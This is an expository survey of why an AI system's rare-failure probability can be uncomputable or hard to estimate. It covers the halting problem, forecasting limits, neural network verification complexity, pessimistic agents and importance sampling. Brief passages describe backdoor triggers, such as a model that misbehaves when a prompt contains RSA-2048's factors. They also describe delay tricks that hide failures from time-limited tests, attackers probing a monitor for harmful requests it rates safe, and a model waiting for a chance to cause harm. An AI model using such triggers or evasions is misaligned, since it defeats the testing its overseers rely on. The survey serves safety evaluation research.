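The agent with k random bits runs P only if all k bits are 0, so its failure probability p is at most 2^-k whatever P does. This is a sound upper bound, a calculated number that is guaranteed never to be below p. For k = 30, it is about 9.3 × 10^-10, so ten billion uses would produce at most about nine failures on average. For k = 60, the chance of even one failure in ten billion uses is below one in a hundred million. A developer could rely on this bound without knowing whether P halts. For k = 10, however, the bound allows an average of almost ten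 million failures in ten billion uses, so whether P halts becomes very important.

No algorithm can give useful sound bounds for all systems, though. Suppose an algorithm always finished with a sound upper bound, and the bound was below 1 for every agent that never fails. For an agent with k = 0, a bound below 1 would mean that p is not 1, so P never halts. A bound of 1 or more would mean that the agent can fail, so P halts. The algorithm would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Every algorithm that always gives sound bounds must give the useless bound of 1 or more to some agents that never fail. There must be infinitely many of these agents, because a programmer could fix finitely many bad cases by listing them.

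These theorems are less of an obstacle for a developer who has one system to assess. They rule out a single method that works for every program, but they don't show that any particular program is impossible to analyse, and a developer can choose to build systems that are easy to analyse. A tool that proves good bounds for those systems and returns no answer for the rest is consistent with the theorems.

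This is harder to apply to trained models. In the example, anyone reading the code can see that the agent draws k random bits before doing anything dangerous. A neural network may also misbehave only under some rare condition, but nobody wrote that condition down, and the developer may be unable to find it. If the condition depends on the user's input instead of random bits, its probability can rise sharply once users discover it, as with a jailbreak.

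A developer can, however, limit the probability of some harms by randomly restricting a model's access to tools. Suppose an agent needs a certain tool to cause a certain harm, and the developer's software makes that tool available in a randomly chosen one in a thousand tasks. The probability of that harm is then at most 0.001 per task, regardless of how the model works internally. This assumes that the agent cannot bypass the software or carry a plan over from one task to the next. The drawback is that the agent cannot use the tool in the other 999 tasks.

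### What a time limit changes

Suppose the agent must stop after T steps, and a run that reaches the limit without a failure counts as harmless. The agent can then use at most T random bits, so there are finitely many possible runs. A time limit therefore makes p computable in principle, even if there are too many runs to check in practice.

The step limit has to apply to the deployed system. If a tester stops each test after T steps but the deployed agent can run for longer, the result is again only a lower bound on the real failure probability. That bound may be 0 for an agent that fails one step after the limit.

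A long run without halting is good evidence that a program picked at random will never halt. Calude and Stay showed that most programs either halt quickly or never halt, and *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) connects this result with experiments on very small programs. The result does not support the same inference for programs that AI agents write and run, because those programs are not picked at random. A program that counts to 10^18 and then deletes a file is short and easy to write, and someone could use this kind of delay to hide a failure from a time-limited test.

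A time limit on each task may not limit the whole deployment. If an agent keeps notes between tasks, it can continue a calculation from one task in the next, so a thousand one-hour tasks can amount to a single thousand-hour calculation. The probability of failure within one task, starting from given notes, is still computable, but the probability that the agent ever fails may not be if both the number of tasks and the length of the notes are unlimited.

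### Which AI systems count as unbounded programs

A language model produces each token with a forward pass, a single run through the layers of its network. The size of the network and the length of the text determine the number of operations in a forward pass, so every pass finishes. This makes p computable for a model whose inputs and outputs have a maximum length.

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a deterministic model that reads text of limited length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. He then shows that a model that can also read and write an external memory can be Turing complete, meaning that it can run any program. Using only prompts, and without changing the model's parameters, he had the language model Flan-U-PaLM 540B simulate a small universal Turing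 machine. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and a universal one can run any program.

Schuurmans's construction needed extra software to pass text between the model and the memory. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) removes this requirement. The model reads a window that moves along a text and adds its output to the end, so the growing text serves as the memory.

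*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single model with an agent. It proves that no transformer, the type of network used in most language models, can do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length if it calculates with a fixed number of decimal places and reads the whole text at every step. This is true even if the transformer writes out its reasoning, because the network can eventually no longer distinguish distant positions in the text after rounding, and very small weights round to zero.

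Qiao and colleagues prove that for any Turing machine, one can build an agent that computes the same results. The agent consists of two transformers, a memory and a few simple tools, which it runs in a loop. In each round, which corresponds to one step of the Turing machine, one transformer chooses the next action or stops the loop, the other carries out the action, and a tool writes the result to the memory. The agent can run for any number of rounds. No general method can calculate the failure probability of agents like this one.

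The proof uses transformers built for the purpose, which never make mistakes, whereas trained models do make them. Qiao and colleagues also tested real models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. The model GLM4.5-air answered 73% correctly in a single response and 83% when it worked as an agent, doing one operation at a time. An agent that gets about one in six of these expressions wrong cannot reliably simulate a long computation. But a real agent seldom has to simulate a program itself. If it can use a command line, it can start the program P with a single command, and an ordinary computer will run P without mistakes. A coding agent with no time limit is therefore already close to the agent in the example.

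Real computers also have limited memory, unlike Turing machines. *Neural Paging* (2026), which gives another proof that agents with memory are Turing complete, states that the external memory must grow with the input. The halting problem is solvable in principle for a computer with a fixed amount of memory. A computer with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states, so a program that takes more steps than that without outside input must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. If the program tosses coins as it runs, an algorithm can calculate p by solving a system of equations with one unknown for each state.

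In this strict sense, no physical agent running on its own has an uncomputable failure probability. But 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10^90 possible states, and a laptop has trillions of bits, so checking every state is as impractical as waiting to see whether P halts. A developer who wants an upper bound on p for an agent with a command line and no step limit will have to derive it from the agent's design, as with the k random bits.

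## Why no forecaster can learn every event probability

The agents in the halting examples had uncomputable failure probabilities even though their code was written out in full. A forecaster usually has less information. Whether a chat model fails tomorrow depends partly on what its users type, and nobody has a program that generates their messages. The forecaster has only a record of which past rounds had failures, and must learn from it the probability of a failure in the next round.

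### Putnam's diagonal argument

Rudolf Carnap tried to define, by a formula, how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. In *‘Degree of confirmation’ and inductive logic* (1963, reprinted 1979), the philosopher Hilary Putnam set out to show that no such definition can be adequate. According to Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam took Carnap to be looking for a universal learning machine. Such a machine would have to be computable and eventually detect every computable pattern, so that its forecasts approached certainty about the correct next outcome.

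Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that no computable forecaster can learn every event probability. For any computable forecaster, we can construct a sequence of 0s and 1s in which the next outcome is 1 if the forecaster gives 1 a probability of at most one half, and 0 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the forecaster is, yet the forecaster never gives the actual outcome a probability above one half. A program that generates the sequence would predict it perfectly.

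The same argument works for rare events. Suppose failures are possible only in every millionth round, and the rule above decides whether one occurs. Failures then happen at most once in a million rounds, but the forecaster still gives a probability of at most one half to the actual outcome in every round where a failure is possible.

Real events are often not arranged to defeat a forecaster, but an attacker with a copy of a monitoring system can look for harmful requests that it rates as safe.

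A universal forecaster exists if it doesn't have to be computable. Sterkenburg describes a mixture that gives some weight to every computable probability model of the sequence. It forecasts with the weighted average and shifts weight towards models that gave a high probability to what happened. If one of these models generates the events, the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. But no algorithm can compute this mixture, because computing it would require a list of exactly those programs that always return a forecast.

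Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin tried to avoid this problem by including programs that sometimes hang. An algorithm can list all of these programs and compute rising lower bounds that converge to the mixture's probability for any given record. But a forecast of failure is the probability of the record followed by a failure, divided by the probability of the record alone. As the lower bounds on both numbers rise, the ratio can move either way, so a later approximation may be worse than an earlier one. Anyone who uses the method has to stop calculating at some point to make a forecast. As Sterkenburg points out, if an algorithm decides when to stop, the result is a computable forecaster, and Putnam's argument applies again.

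A developer can instead choose a narrower family of models that an algorithm can list. The mixture over that family is computable and learns any process in the family, but it is not guaranteed to learn processes outside it.

Even within the family, the guarantee does little to limit the error on a single rare failure. Sterkenburg measures forecasts by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a model with starting weight w by at most log(1/w). With w = 1/1,024 and base-2 logarithms, the limit is 10 bits, which is also the loss from giving a probability of 1/1,024 to one event that then happens. The mixture could therefore give a catastrophe about a 0.1% chance when one of its models had predicted it with certainty.

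### Calibration

A weaker requirement is that forecasts match frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability α, the event happens in the long run in a fraction α of the rounds where the forecast was α. If a failure occurs every millionth round, a forecaster that always forecasts 10^-6 is calibrated, even though it never identifies which rounds have failures.

Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a forecaster who takes every probability from one joint distribution over future events must, under that distribution, be certain of being calibrated, but the distribution may be wrong. Kim (2024), in *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, describes a 1985 counterexample by David Oakes in which the true chance of the event depends on the forecast. If the forecast x is at most one half, the true chance is x + 1/2, and if it is higher, the true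 chance is 1 - x. The event therefore happens 80% of the time after a forecast of 30%, and 20% of the time after a forecast of 80%. Kim thinks this also undermines Dawid's theorem, but the theorem concerns only what the forecaster's own distribution implies, which Oakes's example doesn't change.

Dawid replied to Oakes in the same year with a simpler example, in which the event always happens when the forecast is at most one half and never happens when it is higher. Every deterministic forecasting rule is therefore badly calibrated on some sequence. Unlike Putnam's argument, this one does not assume that the rule is computable, so unlimited computing power would not help.

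Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that, for any sequence of outcomes, a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be calibrated to any desired accuracy with high probability. This holds even if an opponent who knows the forecaster's method picks the outcomes, as long as the opponent doesn't see the current forecast before choosing.

A short proof by Sergiu Hart treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and an opponent who chooses the outcomes. If the opponent had to announce in advance a random method for choosing them, the forecaster could calculate the chance of the event in each round and forecast it to the nearest hundredth. Over enough rounds, these forecasts would be calibrated to within about a hundredth. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a forecaster who may randomise can do equally well without the announcement.

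For rare events, this guarantee is nearly worthless. Rounding to the nearest hundredth turns every chance below 0.5% into 0. If an event happens once in a million rounds, a forecaster that always predicts 0 is calibrated to within 10^-6 without learning anything. It would be just as well calibrated if the event never happened in a billion rounds except in the last thousand, when it happened every time. The additive error is tiny, but a forecast of 0 is not within any fixed factor of a positive probability.

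Requiring calibration to within 10^-7 would rule out the constant forecast of 0, but measuring a frequency of about 10^-6 that precisely takes roughly 400 million independent rounds. Calibration at this level therefore needs as much data as direct testing.

### Learning the true probabilities

Kim considers a machine with unlimited time and memory that tries to learn the objective probabilities by which the world generates events. Her main theorem is that the machine can learn such a probability if and only if it can observe that probability directly. To do so, it must have access, at least in principle, to the whole relevant population and calculate the frequency in it. For example, a machine that can inspect all 10,000 items in a warehouse can learn what fraction are faulty. For events over time, the population may be an endless series, with the probability as the event's long-run frequency.

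The theorem assumes that the true probability of tomorrow's event is conditional on all the facts up to today, whether or not anyone knows them. It also assumes that the circumstances that give an event a particular probability keep recurring, with a chance that does not shrink to zero.

Under Kim's demanding definition of learning, the machine's probability must equal the true one exactly in all but finitely many rounds, and the machine must be certain of this. She shows that a machine that learns is guaranteed to be calibrated, then describes a game in which Nature sets the true probability and the machine tries to match it. If the machine has to forecast without seeing Nature's choice, she argues, there is a positive chance of infinitely many mismatches, so calibration is not guaranteed. Even if the true probability settles at some value, the machine fails to learn it unless it is certain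 that the value has settled.

The argument about mismatches seems to need a further assumption, because a positive chance of a mismatch in each of infinitely many rounds does not imply a positive chance of infinitely many mismatches. For example, if the chance is 1/2 in the first round and halves each round after that, the expected number of mismatches is one.

The negative conclusion depends heavily on the definition of learning. When a tester runs a fixed model on independent draws from D, the failure probability is p in every round, and the observed failure rate converges to p. A statistician would say that the tester is learning p. Kim's definition requires the machine to reach the exact value with certainty, so convergence alone doesn't count as learning. A safety claim needs neither an exact value nor certainty. The rule of three gives an upper bound on p with 95% confidence after finitely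 many tests, which is compatible with Kim's theorem.

Her true probability may also be a different quantity from p. If the facts up to today already determine whether the next request will cause a failure, the true probability of that failure is 0 or 1, whereas p is an average over D.

Kim's conclusion about changing processes is more useful in practice. A machine can learn without assuming that events are independent, but it must assume that the probability stays the same across the rounds it learns from. That assumption may not hold for a deployed model whose users keep finding new ways to attack it.

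### Conditioning on a rare event

A developer may want to know the chance of failure given a rare warning sign, such as an unusual reading inside the machine learning model. Even a complete and computable probability model may not let the developer compute that chance. Nathanael Ackerman, Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy proved in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (2019) that a joint distribution can be computable while a conditional distribution derived from it is not.

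A simple construction shows how this can happen. Suppose we number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and pick program n with probability 2^-n. We then generate an endless sequence X of fair random bits, except that if program n halts at step h, bit h is 1 with probability 1/3 instead of 1/2. The joint distribution of n and X is computable, because we can find the probability of n together with any first k bits by running program n for k steps.

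Now suppose someone learns all of X and wants the probability that the program was n. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to 2^-n times a factor that depends on whether the program halts:

- 1 if program n never halts
- 2/3 if it halts at step h and bit h is 1
- 4/3 if it halts at step h and bit h is 0.

Comparing this with the probability of a program known never to halt reveals the factor, even if both are approximate. An algorithm that could calculate the conditional probabilities from X would therefore solve the halting problem.

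This example conditions on one exact infinite sequence, which has probability zero. Conditioning on an event B with a positive, computable probability is always possible in principle, because

Pr[failure | B] = Pr[failure and B] / Pr[B],

and an algorithm can calculate both numbers until the ratio is accurate enough. The cost depends on how rare B is. If B has probability 10^-12, getting the ratio to within 0.01 requires both numbers to within about 5 × 10^-15. With random sampling, B would appear only once in a trillion draws on average. Ackerman, Freer and Roy also show that conditioning becomes computable when measurements contain independent random noise with a known, sufficiently smooth distribution, so their negative result doesn't apply to many ordinary statistical models.

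### Avoiding an event without estimating its probability

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, instead design an agent that avoids unprecedented events without estimating how likely they are. The agent considers many world-models, which predict the observations and rewards that follow each action, and updates their weights on new evidence. At each step it selects the most probable models until they hold a fraction β of the total weight, say 95%. It then chooses the plan whose worst-case expected reward across these models is highest.

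The agent can also let a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe, choose the action. The agent defers when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's worst case, or when every plan has a worst case of zero reward.

For an event E, consider a disaster model that matches the true world until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. If w is the starting weight of this model, the guarantee is that

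Pr[the agent ever causes E for the first time] ≤ (1 - β)/w.

The proof relies on the fact that no evidence can distinguish the disaster model from the true one before E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. The true model's weight is also unlikely to fall far below its starting value, so if β is close enough to 1, the disaster model probably stays among those the agent considers. In that model, any action that causes E is worth nothing, so the agent chooses another action or defers to the mentor. The designers don't need to describe E, or even be able to recognise it.

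The required pessimism can be extreme. If the disaster model has a starting weight of 2^-100, keeping the risk below 1% requires 1 - β to be below about 8 × 10^-33. An agent this pessimistic would probably defer to its mentor very often at first. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero and that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, but they give no bound on how long this takes.

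The guarantee does not cover the mentor's actions, so E is unlikely to ever happen only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause it. The agent's models must also include the true world. Including a very broad class of programs makes this assumption more likely to hold, but brings back the computability problems of Solomonoff's mixture.

The theorem is also limited for rare events because it defines E by the history so far and the agent's next action, not by what follows. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an explosion. If E is the explosion, the disaster model lowers the action's expected reward by only about a billionth, and the agent may take the risk. The designers could extend the guarantee to such gambles by defining E as any action whose risk exceeds some limit. But if the mentor sometimes takes risks above that limit, E soon has a precedent and the guarantee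 no longer applies.

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is practical only with very simple world-models. Their approximate algorithm goes through every sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a planning horizon. With ten actions, ten observations, two reward levels and rewards that count 1% less for each step of delay, planning to an accuracy of 0.01 requires looking 459 steps ahead, which gives about 10^1056 sequences. They suggest that faster approximations may preserve the safety result in practice, but the theorem does not cover them.

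## Probabilities that are computable but too costly to compute

For most neural networks, trying every possible input would eventually give p, but this would take too much computation to be practical. Cohen and Hutter's planning algorithm has the same limitation. It would eventually finish on 10^1056 sequences, but nobody will ever run it on that many. The halting problem is different, because no amount of computing time is certain to settle it.

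Checking every possible input quickly becomes impractical as inputs grow. An input of n yes-or-no values can take 2^n forms. For n = 20 that is about a million, which a laptop can check in seconds. For n = 100 it is about 1.3 × 10^30, and a computer that checked a billion inputs a second would need about 40 trillion years. Even a computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more values in the same time.

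Nobody has proved that checking every input is necessary, but there is good reason to doubt that a much faster method exists. A method that worked quickly for every network would also quickly solve a famous problem about logical formulas, for which researchers have never found a fast algorithm.

### A network that fails when a formula is true

The Alignment Research Center gives this example of a formula with five variables, each of which is either true or false:

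(x1 or not x3 or x4) and (not x2 or x3 or not x5) and (x2 or not x4 or x5).

Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true when all its clauses are true. An assignment of values that makes the formula true is a satisfying assignment. 3-SAT is the problem of determining whether a formula of this kind, with up to three terms in each clause, has a satisfying assignment.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes how to turn any such formula into a neural network, using a construction that Katz and colleagues published in 2017. The network's inputs are the formula's variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

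1. For each term of the form "not x", it calculates 1 - x.
2. For each clause, it adds up the values of the terms to get a sum s, and calculates 1 - max(0, 1 - s). The result is 0 if every term is 0, and 1 otherwise.
3. It adds up the results for all the clauses.

The final number equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment makes the formula true. If the failure detector flags that number (3 in the example), the network fails on exactly the satisfying assignments. When all assignments are equally likely, p is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula.

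These steps are all ordinary neural network operations, and the network is about as large as the formula, so the translation is quick. The translation requires inputs of exactly 0 or 1. If the inputs could be fractions, setting them all to one half would give each clause in the example a sum of 1.5, and the network would fail whether or not the formula had a satisfying assignment.

### Finding, counting and estimating failures

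3-SAT is in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. 3-SAT is also NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no fast algorithm for 3-SAT exists, although nobody has proved it. Because the network above can fail exactly when its formula has a satisfying assignment, deciding whether a network's p is above zero is also NP-hard.

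Calculating p exactly requires counting the failing inputs, not just deciding whether any exist. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, and a problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting a network's failing inputs is #P-hard. Their proof uses Leslie Valiant's 1979 result that counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula is #P-hard. They translate the formula into a network in which each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one failing input, so the two counts are equal.

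Counting failures can be hard even when finding one is trivial. Suppose we reverse the detector, so that the network fails when the formula is false. We can find a failure by picking any clause and choosing values that make all its terms false. Calculating p exactly is still as hard as before, because the new p is 1 minus the old one. But p is easy to estimate, because a clause with three different variables is false for one assignment in eight, which makes p at least 1/8. Ten thousand random inputs will usually give an estimate within about 5% of the true value.

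Even a rough estimate of p can be hard to compute for the original network. An estimate within a fixed factor of p, even a factor of a million, would show whether p is 0, and so whether the formula has a satisfying assignment. Producing such an estimate for every network is therefore NP-hard.

As with the halting problem, excluding systems that never fail does not make p easier to estimate. We can add k extra inputs that the formula ignores and make the network also fail when all n + k inputs are 0. Then p is 2^-(n+k) if the formula has no satisfying assignment and at least 2^-n if it has one. For large k, a rough estimate of p is therefore still enough to determine whether the formula has a satisfying assignment.

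However, estimating p to within a small factor is not much harder than finding out whether failures exist. *The Complexity of Approximate Counting* (Stockmeyer, 1983) shows that an algorithm that uses random numbers can quickly estimate the number of solutions to within a few per cent, if it has access to an imaginary device that answers any NP question at once.

One way to estimate the number of satisfying assignments is to add random conditions to the formula. Each condition requires the number of true variables in a random set to be even or odd, depending on a coin toss, and removes about half of the satisfying assignments. If 40 conditions usually leave at least one satisfying assignment but 44 almost never do, the original number was probably around 2^42. To sharpen the estimate, one can join 100 copies of the formula, each with its own variables, which raises the number of satisfying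 assignments to the 100th power. An estimate within a factor of 16 for the joined formula then gives the original number to within about 3%.

A program that could quickly decide whether a network has any failures, including under extra conditions like these, would therefore be almost enough to estimate even a very small p. Exact counting is probably still infeasible, even with Stockmeyer's method.

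Some safety questions also appear harder than finding a single failure. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted by whoever supplied the training data. To find one, a tester has to determine whether any trigger works on all the relevant inputs. Even checking one proposed trigger can be hard, because the tester has to show that it doesn't fail on any of those inputs.

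### Why additive error is cheap

A small additive error takes far less work. Suppose a tester runs the system on m independent random inputs and uses the observed failure rate as the estimate. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that

Pr[the estimate is off by e or more] ≤ 2e^(-2me²),

where the first e on the right is the base of natural logarithms. To avoid the clash, write a for the additive error. The right-hand side is then 2 exp(-2ma²), and setting it to 5% gives

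m = ln(40)/(2a²).

For a = 0.01, m is about 18,400. The formula does not include the size of the system, so the same number of tests is enough for a network with five inputs and for a language model with a trillion parameters, although each test of the language model takes more computation.

This does not conflict with the hardness results, because for any p below 1%, an estimate of 0 is accurate enough and requires no tests. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, a forum post, illustrates this with a lock that opens with only one combination. Estimating the probability that a random combination opens the lock as 0 is almost exactly right, but it doesn't show whether any combination opens it. Reducing the additive error to 10^-9 would make the estimate more informative, but the number of tests given by Hoeffding's formula would rise to about 1.8 × 10^18.

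### Counting the unsafe inputs of small networks

Marzari and colleagues also tried to count failing inputs in practice. Their exact method uses a verifier, a program that either proves that a region of inputs contains no failure or finds one. They use the verifier to check whether the region contains any unsafe input and whether it contains any safe one. If the region contains both, the method splits it in half and repeats the checks on each half, until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

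This took more than three hours on networks with only two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and it had not finished after 24 hours on networks with five inputs.

The researchers therefore developed an approximate method, which also splits the region, but in a way meant to put half of the unsafe points on each side. It then keeps one side at random. When the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly, the method scales the count back up to the full region. Repeating this 350 times gives a lower bound on the failure rate that is correct with at least 99% confidence, and doing the same for safe inputs gives an upper bound.

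They tested this method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. One of the safety properties they examined holds for all 45 networks, so its true failure rate is 0. For the five networks whose results they report, the method took more than three and a half hours per network and gave upper bounds between 2.26% and 2.88%. By the rule of three at 99% confidence, about 200 random inputs without a failure would give an upper bound of 2.3%, so for rare failures the approximate count was no more informative than a very short random test.

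A verifier used on its own sometimes did much better. On a different safety property, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that one of the ACAS Xu networks had no unsafe inputs. For the same network and property, the exact counting method, which relied on a different verifier, had not finished after 24 hours. The approximate count took 245 minutes and gave only an upper bound of 2.54% on the failure rate. NP-hardness means that no fast method is likely to work for every network, but a verifier can still succeed quickly on a particular one.

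*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) notes that listing all the safe inputs is also #P-hard, since anyone with the complete list could count them. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) finds that networks are no simpler to check when they calculate with low-precision numbers.

Verifiers have nevertheless improved rapidly in recent years, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) points out. *SAVER* (2024) mentions tools that divide up the input region and compute both upper and lower bounds on the failure probability. Size is still the main obstacle. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge for verifiers, and large language models are far bigger and have inputs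 that are much harder to work with.

### Estimating from structure

Instead of counting or sampling, one can try to estimate p from the structure of the system. In the three-clause formula, each clause is false for one assignment in eight and true for the other seven. If we presume that the clauses are independent, the probability that all three are true is

(7/8)^3 ≈ 0.67.

The true value is 20/32, or 0.625. The estimate is too high because no two of these clauses can be false together. The first is false only when x3 is true, and the second only when x3 is false. Similarly, the first and third need opposite values of x4 to be false, and the second and third need opposite values of x2. Each clause rules out four of the 32 assignments, so together they rule out 12. If the clauses were independent, some assignments would make two or three of them false at once, so fewer assignments would be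 ruled out.

The error is small in this example, but it can be enormous in others. The Alignment Research Center warns about variables that appear in many clauses with the same sign. Suppose x1 appears, without "not", in each of 200 clauses, and the clauses have no other variables in common. Presuming that the clauses are independent gives an estimate of (7/8)^200, or about 2.5 × 10^-12. But half of all assignments make x1 true, and each of those satisfies every clause, so the true probability is just over 0.5. If satisfying the formula were a failure, a developer who relied on this estimate would expect almost no failures in ten billion uses, when there would be about five billion.

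Someone who notices this pattern can correct for it, for example by calculating the probability separately for x1 true and x1 false. The Center describes more general corrections, such as treating the clauses as independent only among assignments with the same number of true variables. Each correction accounts for one kind of structure and can miss others.

Presuming independence works better when a formula has no special structure. Suppose a formula has C clauses, each with three different variables, and a separate coin toss decides whether to put "not" in front of each variable in each clause. Any given assignment then makes each clause true with probability 7/8, independently of the other clauses. The share of satisfying assignments, averaged over all the formulas the coin tosses could produce, is therefore exactly (7/8)^C. The share for a particular formula may be quite different, even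 zero.

### When a failure is harder to find than to estimate

Wu and Hilton give an example in which finding a failure is practically impossible but estimating its probability is easy. SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns an input of almost any length into 256 bits that look random. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, and the failure is one particular output. No known method finds an input with a chosen hash much faster than trying about 2^256 (roughly 10^77) inputs. But if we treat the hash as random, all outputs are about equally likely, so the probability of failure, p, is about 2^-256.

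This estimate assumes that the hash behaves like a random function, and its accuracy also depends on the length of the inputs. If the inputs are random 512-bit strings, about 2^256 of them lead to each output, and the estimate should be extremely accurate. If they are only 256 bits long, a random function would miss about 37% of the possible outputs. For those outputs the true p is 0, and nobody has a practical way to tell which they are. So even in this easy case, the estimate may not be within any fixed factor of p.

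Many methods for estimating small probabilities start by searching for failures. Importance sampling fails in this example because it needs at least one failing input to give an estimate above zero. Methods such as activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to a model's internal values or output scores, don't require this search.

A correct estimate can still be of little use if a trigger is hard to find now but may become known later. *Low Probability Estimation*, an essay by David Matolcsi, describes a model that behaves well until its prompt contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has factorised. A developer who builds a test distribution today cannot give the correct factors more than a tiny probability, so p is also tiny. Once somebody factorises the number, anyone can put the factors in a prompt.

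### Estimates as informed as the training process

The Alignment Research Center aims for estimates that are reasonable given the available information, even if they turn out to be wrong for a particular system. Suppose a process is equally likely to produce a system that never fails or one that fails on exactly one of N equally likely inputs, and nobody can efficiently tell which it produced. The Center considers 1/(2N) a reasonable estimate of the failure probability. This is the average over the systems that the process produces, although it is not correct for any of them. For a system that does fail, the estimate is half the true probability, so it is not a sound upper bound.

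For a trained model, p is harder to estimate, because training selects the model's parameters for a purpose. Suppose a model causes harm whenever its input satisfies a certain formula. Then (7/8)^C would be a fair estimate of p if training had picked the formula at random, but it could be far too low if training had favoured formulas with many satisfying assignments.

The Center replies that the information needed to correct the estimate must have been available during training, since the training process used it to select the formula. Training also finished in a practical amount of time. The Center therefore hopes to run a second process alongside training, starting from an estimate for a random model and updating it as training changes the parameters. This estimate might miss purely accidental harm, but the Center hopes it would reveal a model that sometimes causes harm deliberately, because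 deliberate harm depends on something that training put in the model.

Matolcsi, who used to work at the Center, objects that nobody has explained this standard clearly. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". The response could reach that ending in many unlikely ways, and he cannot say what it would mean to have as much information about their total probability as the training process has. He says he spent a year at the Center trying to understand the idea and still cannot explain it.

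He finds a second interpretation clearer. A model that is waiting for a chance to cause harm may have its own estimate of how likely that chance is, and a developer could try to extract the estimate. But this is the same problem as extracting any other belief that a model hides, and methods that follow probabilities through a network's layers do not seem to help.

The objection seems right about the original standard, which describes what an estimate should take into account but gives no way to check whether it does. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* later proposed a more precise version, in which every training algorithm should have an explaining algorithm that takes about as long to run and produces a description of the trained model's structure. Given this description, an estimator should be at least as accurate, on average, as random sampling with the same computing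 time. This version replaces the question of what training "knows" with limits on time and error, which researchers can test.

The estimator has to be "mechanistic", a term the Center admits it has not formally defined. Roughly, it means that the estimator may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose it runs a model on 100 of 2^n equally likely inputs and the model fails every time. Unless the estimator has a structural reason or other evidence beyond these runs to expect more failures, it should return 100/2^n, whereas random sampling would suggest that p is close to 1.

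The accuracy requirement is also weak for rare failures, because it limits additive error. In its simplest form, for a budget of m samples, it requires an estimate q to satisfy

(q - p)² ≤ p(1 - p)/m.

If q is 0, this holds whenever p is at most 1/(m + 1). When m is a million, an estimator that always returned 0 would be accurate enough for every system with a failure probability below about one in a million. The Center expects that an estimator that matches sampling on all systems would do much better than sampling when applied to trained networks, because trained networks have a lot of structure to exploit. The approach's usefulness for rare failures would depend on this improvement, since meeting the stated requirement is not enough.

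Cryptographic results show that networks can have rare failures that no efficient test finds. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a related reason for observing training. If someone had deliberately scrambled a model's parameters to hide how it works, analysing the finished model might be hopeless, but a record of its training could still show how the structure arose. So far, the Center's methods work best on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports estimates that beat random sampling for a simple type of network with many neurons in each layer, but only before training, when the parameters are still random. The Center says it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of using a trained network's structure to improve estimates.

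## Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

Random testing for a rare failure uses almost all its computing time on inputs that the system handles correctly. A tester who has some idea which inputs cause failures can use importance sampling, which draws those inputs more often and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

### Importance sampling

Write D(x) for the probability of input x under the original distribution, and Q(x) for its probability under a distribution that the tester chooses. The failure probability is the total probability of the failing inputs:

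p = Σ D(x) C(M(x)), summed over all inputs x.

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) gives

p = Σ Q(x) × [D(x)/Q(x)] × C(M(x)).

To estimate p, the tester draws n inputs from Q, counts each failure as D(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, and divides the total by n. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly p, as long as Q gives some probability to every failing input that can occur under D.

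Suppose a medical chatbot receives one of a million equally likely prompts. It fails on ten of them, all among the 1,000 prompts about drug doses, so p = 10^-5. A tester who suspects the dose prompts takes half the test inputs from those 1,000 and half from the other 999,000. Each dose prompt then has probability 1/2,000 instead of 1/1,000,000, so it gets a weight of 0.002, the original probability divided by the new one. A draw is one of the ten failing prompts with probability 0.005, and 0.005 × 0.002 = 10^-5, which equals p. Ten thousand draws would produce about 50 failures and a typical error of about 14%. Random testing would need five million draws for the same precision.

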